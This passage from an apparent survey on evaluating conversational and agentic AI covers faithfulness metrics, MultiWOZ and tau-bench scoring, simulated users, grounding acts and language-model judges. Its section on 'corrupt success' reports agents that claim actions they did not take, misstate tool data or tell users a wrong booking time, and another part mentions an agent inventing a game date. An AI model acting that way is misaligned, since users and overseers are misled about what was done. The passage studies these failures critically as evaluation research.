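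Labeling replies with a language model saves time but can badly distort the results. In Chen and colleagues' work, a judge with three worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.93 against model-made labels but 0.69 against human labels. The model-made labels appear to come from the same judge without the examples, so the higher score largely measures how consistent the judge's labels were with and without them.

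Agreement statistics also depend on how much the replies vary in quality. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the source, and their scores correlated at 0.96. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a system in commercial use, three raters had an alpha of 0.01, almost no agreement beyond chance. But their average faithfulness score was 4.78 out of 5, so there was hardly any variation to agree on. The averaged ratings did contain some signal, since they had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with a language model's scores. They are still a weak test of a metric, because the sample had few of the bad replies that a metric needs to catch.

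What raters see also affects their labels. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark of Korean conversations about finance, has people rate the user's question, the system's reply and the whole dialogue separately. At the dialogue level, they check that each turn takes account of earlier ones and adds something new. Reply D would pass a check against the booking record, but a rater with these instructions should notice that the user had already given the number of guests.

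### MTRAG: whole conversations with retrieved passages

*MTRAG* tests systems that search a document collection during the conversation and base their replies on the passages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To build it, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) had people hold 110 conversations, averaging 7.7 turns each, with such a system and correct its replies as they went. The corrected replies became the references. Each test gives a model the whole conversation up to one of the user's questions.

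Three people then compared replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B with the references on 159 of these tests. They scored each reply from 1 to 4 for faithfulness, appropriateness, naturalness and completeness, and chose the better reply in each pair. On questions that the passages could at least partly answer, the references won 59% of their comparisons, and each model won 47% to 48%.

| Metric | What it compares the reply with | Correlation with human preference |
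|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge with a reference | Reference reply and passages | 0.33 |
| Combined ROUGE-L and BERTScore measures | Reference reply and passages | 0.24 |
| RAGAS faithfulness | Passages | 0.01 |
| RAGAS answer relevance | User's question | −0.03 |
| Language-model judge without a reference | Passages | −0.17 |

RAGAS faithfulness, which uses a language model to check whether the passages support a reply's claims, correlated well with the faithfulness scores people gave but was unrelated to which reply they preferred. A version of BERTScore that compares the reply with the passages also correlated well with the faithfulness scores. Both metrics therefore measured faithfulness as intended, but people also cared about other things when choosing a reply.

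The comparison probably overstates how well the top two metrics correlate with human judgments. The human references seem to be among the replies compared, and a metric that scores a reply by its similarity to the reference gives the reference itself the highest score. Since people also preferred the references, this alone would produce some correlation.

The human agreement figures also look better than they are. Katsis and colleagues report 89.6% agreement on faithfulness, but they count a reply as agreed if two raters gave the same score and the third was at most one point away. Most scores were high, which makes agreement by chance likely. Raters who scored at random, giving 4 to 70% of replies, 3 to 20%, 2 to 7% and 1 to 3%, would meet this standard on 74% of replies.

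MTRAG also shows that newer metrics still have the problem with generic replies seen in BEGIN. On 55 questions that the passages couldn't answer, the reference replies usually said so. RAGAS faithfulness gave them an average of 0.18, while GPT-4o, which usually tried to answer anyway, got 0.19. Katsis and colleagues fixed this by first using a language model to detect whether a reply admits to not knowing. If the passages don't contain an answer, such a reply scores 1 and any attempt to answer scores 0. If they do, admitting ignorance scores 0. With this rule, the references' average rose to 0.87 and GPT-4o's only to 0.20.

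Testing only the first turn would have made most of the models look more faithful. Under the same rule, GPT-4o's faithfulness score fell from 0.86 on first turns to 0.74 on later ones, and Mixtral 8x22B's fell from 0.82 to 0.58.

Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) applied the same metrics to newer models and 666 new conversations in *MTRAG-UN*. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest faithfulness score of the models, 0.65, compared with 0.85 for the human-written replies. DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-OSS models had become much better at saying they didn't know. The researchers also replaced the judge model and found that the new judge's scores correlated with human ratings as well as the old judge's, or slightly better. That check appears to reuse human ratings of replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so it doesn't show how well the metrics work on replies from newer models.

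### Combining metrics

Combining metrics might work better than using any one alone, because they make different mistakes. For example, language-model judges tend to accept too many replies, while exact matching rejects too many. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) trained an Explainable Boosting Machine to predict human scores from a set of metrics. This type of model shows how much each metric contributes to the prediction. They had 100 human judgments per task type, all on output from Llama 3.1 8B.

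| Task | Best single metric | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Summaries of a conversation | 0.578 | 0.581 |

The combination correlated more strongly with human scores on all four tasks, but only the gain on long answers is large. With 100 judgments, a correlation of 0.461 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.60, so the improvement to 0.507 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also tested the combination on only part of the data, which makes its figures even less certain.

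For questions about a conversation, the best single metric was lexical match, which checks whether the reply contains the correct answer. A language-model judge whose score took its confidence into account came next at 0.427, but the same model reached only 0.232 when it scored replies on a five-point scale. When the metrics were combined, word-overlap metrics had 30% of the weight, graph metrics 24%, matching 23%, language-model judges 15% and BERTScore 8%.

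Graph metrics, which turn each text into a network of concepts and compare the networks, had the most weight on the other three tasks, even though none of them alone correlated above 0.26 with human scores. One likely reason is that there were more of them. If the combination for questions about a conversation used all the metrics listed for that task, the two matching metrics had about 12% of the weight each, the three overlap metrics 10% each and the four graph metrics 6% each.

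Matching may have done well because the raters compared each reply with a known correct answer, whereas AIS raters compare it with the source text. Matching needs a correct answer for every question, and some of the dataset's answers were useless. For a garbled question about what "time of day" a White House correspondent and returning federal workers had in common, the "correct" answer was "For the first time".

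## Task success: checking the outcome of the conversation

A task-success metric also needs a correct answer for every test, but it compares that answer with what the conversation achieved instead of with the wording of a reply. Someone sets the user's goal before the conversation starts, and a program later checks whether the system met it. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues, 2021) divides such a goal into constraints and requests. The constraints describe what the user is looking for, such as a vegetarian restaurant, and the requests are what they want to know about it, such as its phone number.

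### Inform and Success on MultiWOZ

MultiWOZ, long a standard test for booking systems, contains roughly 10,000 conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains and other services. In each, one crowd worker played a customer with a set goal and another played the system. To test a new system, developers give it each conversation up to one of the customer's turns and collect its reply.

The Inform rate is the share of conversations in which the last restaurant, hotel or train that the system offered meets the customer's constraints. The Success rate is the share in which the system also mentioned every detail the customer requested. Many papers add BLEU, as a measure of fluency, to make a single figure:

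combined score = (Inform + Success) / 2 + BLEU

In this sum, one extra point of BLEU makes up for two lost points of Success.

All three scores use "delexicalized" text, in which placeholders replace names, times and other values. In the restaurant example, the reference reply and reply B, which has the wrong time, both become "The [name] has a table at [time] on [day]". B therefore gets a perfect BLEU score, and the wrong time doesn't affect the other two scores either.

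Placeholders also make it hard to tell which restaurant the system offered. The scoring script infers it by searching the database for entries that match the system's record of what the customer wants. Suppose the system fails to record that the customer wants vegetarian food, and the search returns ten restaurants, of which four are vegetarian. The system passes 40% of the time if the script picks one at random, always if the script requires only one of the ten to be vegetarian, and never if it requires all ten to be.

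In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) found all three rules in published work. They re-scored the replies of 13 systems with one script that used the strictest rule.

| | Inform, as published | Inform, re-scored | Success, as published | Success, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAMD | 76.3 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 47.6 |
| UBAR | 95.7 | 83.4 | 81.8 | 70.3 |
| SOLOIST | 85.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
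| HDSA | 82.9 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 79.4 |

SOLOIST moved ahead of UBAR on Success. UBAR's published scores were high because its evaluation had used some of the correct answers. DAMD's Inform rate rose from 57.9 to 73.7 under more lenient rules, so most of its earlier drop came from the script's stricter rules. The 13 systems also used five placeholder styles, which changed BLEU by up to about two points and sometimes changed the ranking.

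Using the same scoring script makes systems' scores comparable, but the scores don't show which system people would prefer. The human replies in MultiWOZ scored 93.7 on Inform and 90.9 on Success. LAVA, a system that was given the correct record of the customer's wishes at every turn, scored higher, with 95.9 and 93.5. Its replies contained only 708 different three-word sequences, compared with 25,212 in the human replies.

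### Comparing the final database

The customer in a MultiWOZ test can't react to the system's mistakes, because the conversation is already written. Newer tests use a second language model as the customer. The best known is τ-bench ("tau-bench"; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. The system under test is an agent, a language model that can use tools such as a database search or a booking function. It must also follow a policy, for example on which tickets are refundable.

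The simulated customer has a hidden instruction with an identity, a goal and some preferences. When the conversation ends, a program computes

r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required strings, such as the amount of a refund. Each is 0 otherwise, and the agent must pass both checks.

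Suppose the restaurant customer's instruction is to book a table for two at the Green Fork on Friday at 7. The four candidate replies might then lead to these outcomes:

| | What happens after the reply | Final database | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The user accepts and the system books | two people, Friday, 7 pm | pass |
| B | The user accepts and the system books | two people, Friday, 9 pm | fail |
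| C | The user asks again and the system books | two people, Friday, 7 pm | pass |
| D | The user repeats the number and the system books | two people, Friday, 7 pm | pass |

This check separates A from B more clearly than any metric so far, and it doesn't depend on wording. But C and D pass too, because it doesn't measure how much effort the user had to make.

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so Yao and colleagues also measure reliability. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimated chance that k attempts all succeed is

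pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in three of four attempts has a pass^2 of 3/6, or 0.5. The final figure is the average over all tasks. In a later test on the shop tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of single attempts, but its pass^4 was only 58%.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same basic structure in two later tests, τ²-bench and IntellAgent.

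### Right booking, wrong information

The database can be correct even if the agent told the user something false. In the restaurant example, the only free table is at 7. The agent might offer a table at 9, get an error from the booking tool, book the table at 7 and reply, "All done, see you on Friday!" The database would be correct, but the user would still expect to eat at 9. The string check would catch this only if the task required the agent to state the time.

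Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call such a result a "corrupt success". They had GPT-5 review τ-bench conversations by three agents: GPT-5 itself, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3. Four of its checks covered whether

- the agent's actions followed the policy
- its statements about the policy were true
- it had really done what it said it had done
- the data it reported matched what the tools returned.

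Two more checks tested whether the agent respected the user's wishes and answered every question. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the agent and the type of task, failed at least one check. With these successes removed, no agent had a pass^4 above 24%.

Some of these failures may be false alarms, which add up over six checks. If GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5% of good conversations on each check, and these errors were independent, it would reject 26% of good conversations overall. False alarms could therefore account for much of the lowest failure rate, but not for a rate of 78%.

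The violation rate also depends on what counts as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 conversations (83%) where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect τ²-bench score. One common violation was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same step. This broke the rules of the test but didn't necessarily mislead anyone, so the 83% is not a rate of false statements.

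### Doing nothing, and doing something else

Sometimes the correct outcome is no change to the database, for example when a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so an agent that does nothing passes the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its shop tasks. GPT-4o's original score on the airline tasks was about 35%, lower than the do-nothing agent's, so an airline score means little without this baseline.

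The opposite error is failing an agent for a valid solution that the task's designer didn't think of. Yao and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the instructions so specific that only one final database was possible. If an instruction didn't name a payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different card each time. They ran an agent on each draft, read the conversation and added details until they found no ambiguity. Cao and colleagues still found tasks that didn't allow for some legitimate solutions. The added detail also makes the simulated customers less realistic, since many people who want dinner on Friday would accept either 7 or 7:30.

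### Simulated users and real ones

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well simulated customers stand in for real ones. They had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, then ran the same agent, GPT-5.2, with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models playing the customer made the tasks easier for the agent than people did.

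The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more information at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A person might write "Hi, I need help with a return" where a simulated customer gives a full name, an email address and an order number.

The choice of simulated customer also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate on the shop tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A gap of that size between two agents in different papers could come entirely from their simulated customers.

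They also compared simulated customers with people in the United States on 18 tasks, spread evenly over six levels of difficulty. The average success rates were close, at 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with people, but the differences were larger at some levels. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. On tasks where it had failed all five times with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. Some of that second difference is probably luck, because five failures don't prove that a task is impossible.

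The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of the time) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). A test with one simulated customer can't reveal such a gap.

Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and said it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Not all of these disagreements are errors in the check. A customer may not notice that the agent ordered the wrong item, and one whose request the agent correctly refused may have answered "no". Still, participants were about as likely to report success after a failed check as after a passed one, so the check is a poor measure of user satisfaction.

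### ToolTurns: three requests in a row

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested agents on a much wider range of tasks, with 2,620 problems and 1,827 tools covering subjects from sport to phones. Each problem starts with a deliberately vague request. In one, the user has heard about a big game and asks when it is. The simulated user has the missing details (here the NBA, Los Angeles, the Lakers and October) and gives them if the agent asks. After the agent answers, the simulated user makes two further requests based on the conversation so far.

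Most of these requests are for information, so there is no final database to compare. A language model, GPT-OSS, judges whether the agent fully met each request. It separately scores the quality of the whole conversation from 0 to 1, covering consistency with the tool results, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability.

| Agent | Requests completed | All three completed | First request | Third request | Quality |
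|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.6% | 39.8% | 74.7% | 68.6% | 0.809 |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.9% | 37.7% | 74.1% | 64.8% | 0.685 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 36.4% | 73.5% | 63.5% | 0.759 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.5% | 33.9% | 67.7% | 62.0% | 0.740 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 61.0% | 29.0% | 65.8% | 60.1% | 0.709 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 60.9% | 29.3% | 67.6% | 57.5% | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.0% | 25.1% | 65.2% | 50.3% | 0.646 |
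| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.3% | 26.0% | 57.6% | 55.5% | 0.817 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.2% | 24.9% | 65.2% | 49.0% | 0.693 |

Every agent completed all three requests in fewer than two in five conversations. Opus 4.8 was the only frontier commercial model tested, so these results don't establish an upper limit for the best agents.

All nine agents did worse on both follow-up requests than on the first. The judging method may explain part of this drop, so it isn't clear evidence that the agents lost track of the conversation. For each request, the judge receives only that part of the conversation. In one case, an agent repeated a wallet balance that a tool had returned during the first request, and the judge, which hadn't received that result, marked the figures as fabricated. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much this lowered the follow-up scores. GPT-OSS's large drop is also partly due to its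 often giving the answer in the wrong format, which left the request open.

### When quality and completion disagree

The agents' rankings by quality and by requests completed had a Spearman correlation of only 0.23. With nine agents, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be much stronger. GPT-5.4 mini is more convincing evidence that the two rankings can differ, because it had the highest quality score but completed 13 percentage points fewer requests than Opus 4.8.

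For example, in one problem a user asked about the features of the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the tool's list of brands stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4 mini reported that it couldn't find Samsung and gave up on all three requests. It scored 0.925 for quality but completed none of them. Opus 4.8 told the user that the phone database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. It completed all three requests but scored only 0.60 for quality.

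Both scores are defensible. GPT-5.4 mini made no claims unsupported by its source text but didn't help the user, while Opus 4.8 helped the user with claims that its source text didn't support. A developer whose agent must keep to its records could reasonably prefer GPT-5.4 mini, even though it completed nothing.

Human labels agreed fairly well with the judge on whether the agent had completed a request (kappa 0.68) and less well on quality (0.53). The gap may be larger than it looks, because the quality figure is a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement.

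Even a judge that agrees with people can still score a reply wrongly when a tool is faulty. One user asked what 11 am Central Time on 30 September would be in Pacific Time. The tool ignored daylight saving and returned 8 am. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 9 am, but the judge failed it for contradicting the tool.

The simulated user can also accept false information. When GPT-OSS invented a Lakers game on 25 October, a real fan might have checked the schedule, but the simulated user had no other source and asked about the game's start time, then about vegetarian food at the fan event.

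*T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also compares completion and quality, testing 12 models on bookings in 25 settings, some of which combined several services. Here a program, rather than a judge, checks completion by testing whether the agent called the right tools with the right details and got the right results. A language model separately rates the conversation from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and coherence.

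GPT-5.4 scored 4.98 for coherence, but its pass^3 was 20.95%. Eleven of the 12 models had coherence scores between 4.74 and 4.99, while their pass^3 ranged from 7% to 41%. Coherence ratings that close together barely help in choosing a booking agent. They also correlate only moderately with human ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.46 on 60 conversations (0.53 for helpfulness ratings).

The pass rates are low partly because an agent must make every tool call in the reference solution and get identical results. An agent that reaches the same booking by a different search can therefore fail. τ-bench's comparison of final databases is a fairer test of task success because the result doesn't depend on which searches led to the booking.

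### Conversations without a checkable goal

Many conversations have no outcome that a program could look up. A person may want advice, an explanation or company, or may decide what they want only after hearing the options. Fellows and colleagues add that users can change their goals in response to the system, and that an expert may be satisfied with less detail than a beginner. Some systems therefore ask users whether their request was resolved, and others use a classifier to guess.

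An older method, PARADISE, predicts user satisfaction from task success, the length of the conversation, the number of speech-recognition errors and similar measures. Under this method, reply D could lose points for the extra turn it causes, which the database check doesn't count. But PARADISE still needs a measure of task success, and even the restaurant conversation doesn't always provide one. The user's first question, "Where can we eat vegetarian?", changes nothing in the database. A program could search the answer for "Green Fork", but it would then reject any other good vegetarian restaurant.

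## Clarification, acknowledgement and repair

In reply D, the system asks "How many are you?" after the user has said "There are two of us." The question would be a good one if the user hadn't given the number, because the only free table seats two. A metric has to track what the user and the system have already established, which linguists call common ground, to score the question properly.

### How people establish common ground

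Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that saying something is not enough to make it shared. They build on *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), which divides a contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one real conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she say no. The man did not succeed in asking his question until she had checked what he said.

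An acknowledgement such as "uh huh" is evidence of understanding. A relevant next turn is also evidence, since someone who answers a question appropriately has probably understood it. When exact details matter, people often repeat them. Callers to British directory enquiries read the phone number back more than 70% of the time. In one example, a speaker gives an address as 49 Skipton Place, the listener repeats it as "forty-one", and the speaker immediately makes a correction, which linguists call a repair.

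People check only until they understand each other well enough for their current purposes, and they try to keep their combined effort low. Reply A ("They can seat you both at seven that evening") lets the user check some of the system's understanding without an extra turn. "Both" shows that the system has registered the number of guests, and "that evening" shows that it has registered the day. The question in reply D shows that the system hasn't registered the number of guests.

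### Why overlap and source checks can't score a question

Suppose the user never said how many people were coming, and the system replied only "How many are you?" Word-overlap metrics and source checkers would give this useful question the same result as the generic reply C, which doesn't advance the booking. As with reply D, they also wouldn't detect whether the user had already given the number.

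Adding reference replies helps only if one of them asks the same question as the system in similar words. Some researchers therefore label what each turn does instead of comparing texts.

### Grounding acts in human and model replies

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three "grounding acts". A clarification request checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood, and an acknowledgement only signals understanding ("I see"). Putting "OK" in front of a question can help tell the first two apart, since a question that then sounds awkward is probably a clarification request. "OK, how many are you?" sounds natural, so D's question is a follow-up.

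The researchers took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English teaching and charity fundraising. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write that turn. GPT-4 then labelled the acts. On conversations that two of the researchers had labelled by hand (kappa 0.72), GPT-4's average F1 was 0.89. Without worked examples in the prompt, its F1 on clarification requests fell from 0.85 to 0.40.

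Each cell below gives the share of human turns with the act, followed by the share of GPT-3.5's turns.

| | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarification requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.9% / 1.1% | 3.1% / 0% |
| Teaching | 12.0% / 11.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 0.6% |
| Fundraising | 8.2% / 1.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% | 0.3% / 0% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than human turns to contain grounding acts. A plain average of the nine drops in the table is about 73%, but the drops vary widely. In teaching, for example, GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers did.

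Frequency alone is a weak measure, because a system that asked a question at every turn would score highest. The researchers therefore also used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model's acts came in the same places as the human's. It averaged 0.11 for follow-up questions, 0.11 for acknowledgements and about zero for clarification requests. People don't agree closely with each other either. Their kappas on the emotional-support conversations were 0.36, 0.30 and 0.48, which are fairer targets for a model than 1.

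Prompting GPT-3.5 to use all three acts shows why both frequency and agreement matter. In emotional support, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its turns to 42%, well above the human 28%. Agreement with people on where to ask them also rose, from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.26. Clarification requests rose from none to 1.2% of turns, but their kappa was slightly below zero, so they hardly ever came where people had asked for clarification.

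Preference training, in which a model learns from choices between two replies, may be part of the cause. In an open model, agreement with people fell as this training went on. In the training data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

### Logged conversations

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real use instead of simulated turns. The logs came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the booking system. They added labels for repairs, for requests that a user rephrases after a misunderstanding, and for "overresponses", which give more than the user reasonably asked for.

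GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels. Three of the researchers labelled 108 messages to check it. They reached a kappa of 0.71 after discussing their early disagreements, many of which were about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. GPT-4o-mini's F1 against their final labels was 0.75 overall and 0.67 on clarifications, but only seven of the messages were clarifications.

| Share of that speaker's turns | User and language model | Two people (MultiWOZ) |
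|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant overresponds | 45% | 5% |
| User repairs a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that language models were three times less likely than people to clarify, but the people in this comparison were the models' own users. The people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ clarified no more often than the models did. Their booking tasks were narrower than most requests to a chatbot, so this doesn't prove that the models clarify enough. How often users had to correct the models is better evidence of a problem.

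Corrections also cluster. In WildChat, 12% of users' first turns were repairs or other signs of a misunderstanding, compared with 30% of turns that followed another such turn. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but difficult requests would produce the same pattern.

### The Rifts benchmark

The 2025 study also introduced Rifts, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat, divided into four groups of about equal size. The correct response is a clarification in two groups, a follow-up question in another, and neither in the last.

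The researchers used a trained model, not human annotators, to label the correct response to each request. The model predicted, from the request alone, what the user would do after the assistant's reply. A predicted repair, for instance, meant that the correct response was a clarification. Across all requests, the model was only somewhat better than chance (0.61, where guessing scores 0.5), so the researchers kept only the requests on which it had been right and most confident. Some of the remaining labels are still debatable. For example, a system fails if it directly answers "What causes tailbone pain?", because the labelled response is a clarification.

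The study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, they were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question, but on only 2% to 3% in each of the other groups. Overall, they averaged 23%, and the best model scored 27%.

The overall score is easy to misread because a system that always asked for clarification would score 50% on the test set. One that never asked anything would score 24%. Shaikh and colleagues raised a small Llama model's score to 54% by using their prediction model to decide when to instruct it to ask. That is only four points better than always asking for clarification, so developers should look at the four groups separately.

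### Comparing the likelihood of two replies

Counting acts such as clarification, acknowledgement and repair requires a person or a language model to label every reply. Mohapatra and colleagues (2024) avoided this labelling by comparing a model's perplexity on replies that respect what the speakers have established with its perplexity on replies that violate it. The model passes if its perplexity is lower on the first kind, meaning that those replies are more predictable to it.

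In the restaurant conversation, the two replies might be "I'll book a table for two" and "I'll book a table for four". They differ in only one word, so averaging over the tokens narrows the gap between their perplexities but shouldn't reverse it. A repair such as "Friday, sorry, I mean Saturday" is a harder test because both days appear in the conversation, and the model has to assign the lower perplexity to the reply with "Saturday".

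Comparing the likelihoods of two replies can show that a model's predictions depend on an established fact, but not what the model would write. Suppose it gives the reply with "two" a probability of 0.002, the reply with "four" 0.0001, and "How many are you?" 0.1. It passes the test by giving "two" a higher probability than "four", but is still far more likely to ask the needless question. Comparing the "two" reply with that question would test for this directly, but the replies would differ in length and wording, and the model might give one a higher probability simply because it is a common phrase.

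### NC-Bench: choosing the right action

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tests the replies models write, using 720 short conversations that each stop just before the assistant's turn. The conversations cover 14 patterns from research on conversation, such as a user asking for a definition, correcting an earlier question or saying "never mind". The tested model writes the next turn, and a judge model labels each sentence with the action it performs. A fixed rule for each pattern lists the actions that pass.

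In one item, the assistant says "I'm really into K-pop right now!" and the user asks, "What did you say?" A reply that reuses some or all of the same words is a repeat and passes. A reply that rewords the message is a paraphrase and fails, although it would pass if the user had asked "What do you mean?" A reply labelled as a new answer fails for either question.

| Model | Basic patterns | With a source passage | Complex requests |
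|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 91.1% | 86.1% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 85.0% | 75.3% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 85.6% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 85.6% | 75.6% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 81.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.0% | 70.0% | 67.2% |

Larger models weren't reliably better, though the test included no frontier model. All seven models were bad at repeating themselves. Together they passed 21% of those items, and 71% of the failures were paraphrases. When the user closed a topic with something like "got it", the models passed 75% of the time, and most of the failures were further explanations.

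Whether a paraphrase is a fault depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan point out that speech fades quickly, while people can reread written messages. Someone who types "What did you say?" can still see the message, so they may well prefer a paraphrase. But someone who misheard a phone number from a voice assistant needs the same digits again.

The complex requests are the most relevant to reply D, because the assistant has to collect details before it can help. The models usually asked for a detail when one was missing, passing 78% to 93% of those items. When a user corrected a detail, pass rates ranged from 35% to 95%, and the models tended to keep asking for information they already had, which is the mistake in D and counts as a failure here. Each model had only 20 correction items, so one item changes its score by five points. D would be awkward to score because it contains two actions,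 an acceptable answer and an unnecessary request for a detail.

To check the judge, Moore and colleagues had one person label 60 replies without seeing the judge's labels, including extra replies from the patterns that models often failed. The person and the judge agreed on whether a reply passed in 57 cases (kappa 0.90) and on the exact action in 47 (kappa 0.75). A second judge model did about as well. These are good results, but the check used only one annotator, so it can't show whether two people would agree on the labels. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for agreement on passing runs from about 86% to 98%.

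### Weighing a question against a guess

None of these counts includes what a question costs the user. Shaikh and colleagues suggest using decision theory to work out when a system should ask. In its simplest form, the system should ask if

cost of asking < (1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess

where p is the probability that its best guess is right.

Suppose an extra turn causes the user 1 unit of inconvenience and a booking for the wrong number of people causes 20. If the user hasn't given the number, and 70% of customers want a table for two, guessing two causes 0.3 × 20 = 6 units on average, so the system should ask. Once the user has said "There are two of us", the chance of a mistake might be 1%. Booking for two without asking then causes 0.2 units on average, so the system shouldn't ask. It also shouldn't ask if the user hasn't given the number but only wants suggestions and can easily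 correct a wrong guess. If that correction causes 2 units, guessing causes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 on average, which is less than the 1 unit caused by asking.

It is often best to state the assumption, as in "I have a table for two at 7". This adds a turn only if the assumption is wrong.

The same penalties can be used to score finished conversations. If B leads to a booking at the wrong time, and C and D each cause one extra turn, A gets a penalty of 0, C and D get 1, and B gets 20 (assuming a wrong time is as bad as a wrong number of people). B ranks last as long as the penalty for a wrong booking is larger than the penalty for one extra turn, so the exact values don't matter here. They matter more when a system has to choose between asking several questions and accepting a small risk of error.

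A clarifying question is also wasted if the system doesn't use the answer. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) recommends testing whether systems abandon their earlier guesses after the user clarifies.

Clarifying questions can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before each recommendation. Two of the three recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one.

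| | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the recommendations matched the preferences people had just given. But acceptance rose almost as much for wrong recommendations as for correct ones. After answering questions, people were also more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the plan that a question had covered (60%) than in the part that neither question covered (43%).

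The people who answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and felt it understood them better. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would therefore have preferred the version whose mistakes people accepted more often.

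## Language models as judges of conversations

A language model can read the conversation, the source text and the reply together, so a single judge could in principle catch the wrong time in reply B, the empty answer in C and the needless question in D. Several of the methods above already use a language model for one step, such as checking a claim or labelling a sentence. This section covers judges that grade a whole reply or conversation. How well they do depends heavily on what the developer asks them.

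### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

The judge's prompt usually contains the conversation history, the source text if there is one, the reply, and a rubric listing the criteria for a good reply. Leaving out any of the context can cause false alarms, as happened in ToolTurns when the judge hadn't received an earlier tool result.

The judge returns a score, a yes or no for each criterion, or a preference between two replies. The wording of the options can affect the judgment. In one prompt from *Play Favorites* (2025), the judge rates how much of an answer is faithful to its context by choosing one of five options, from "none" to "all". Reply B has the right restaurant and day but the wrong time, so a judge could fairly answer "most", even though the error ruins the booking.

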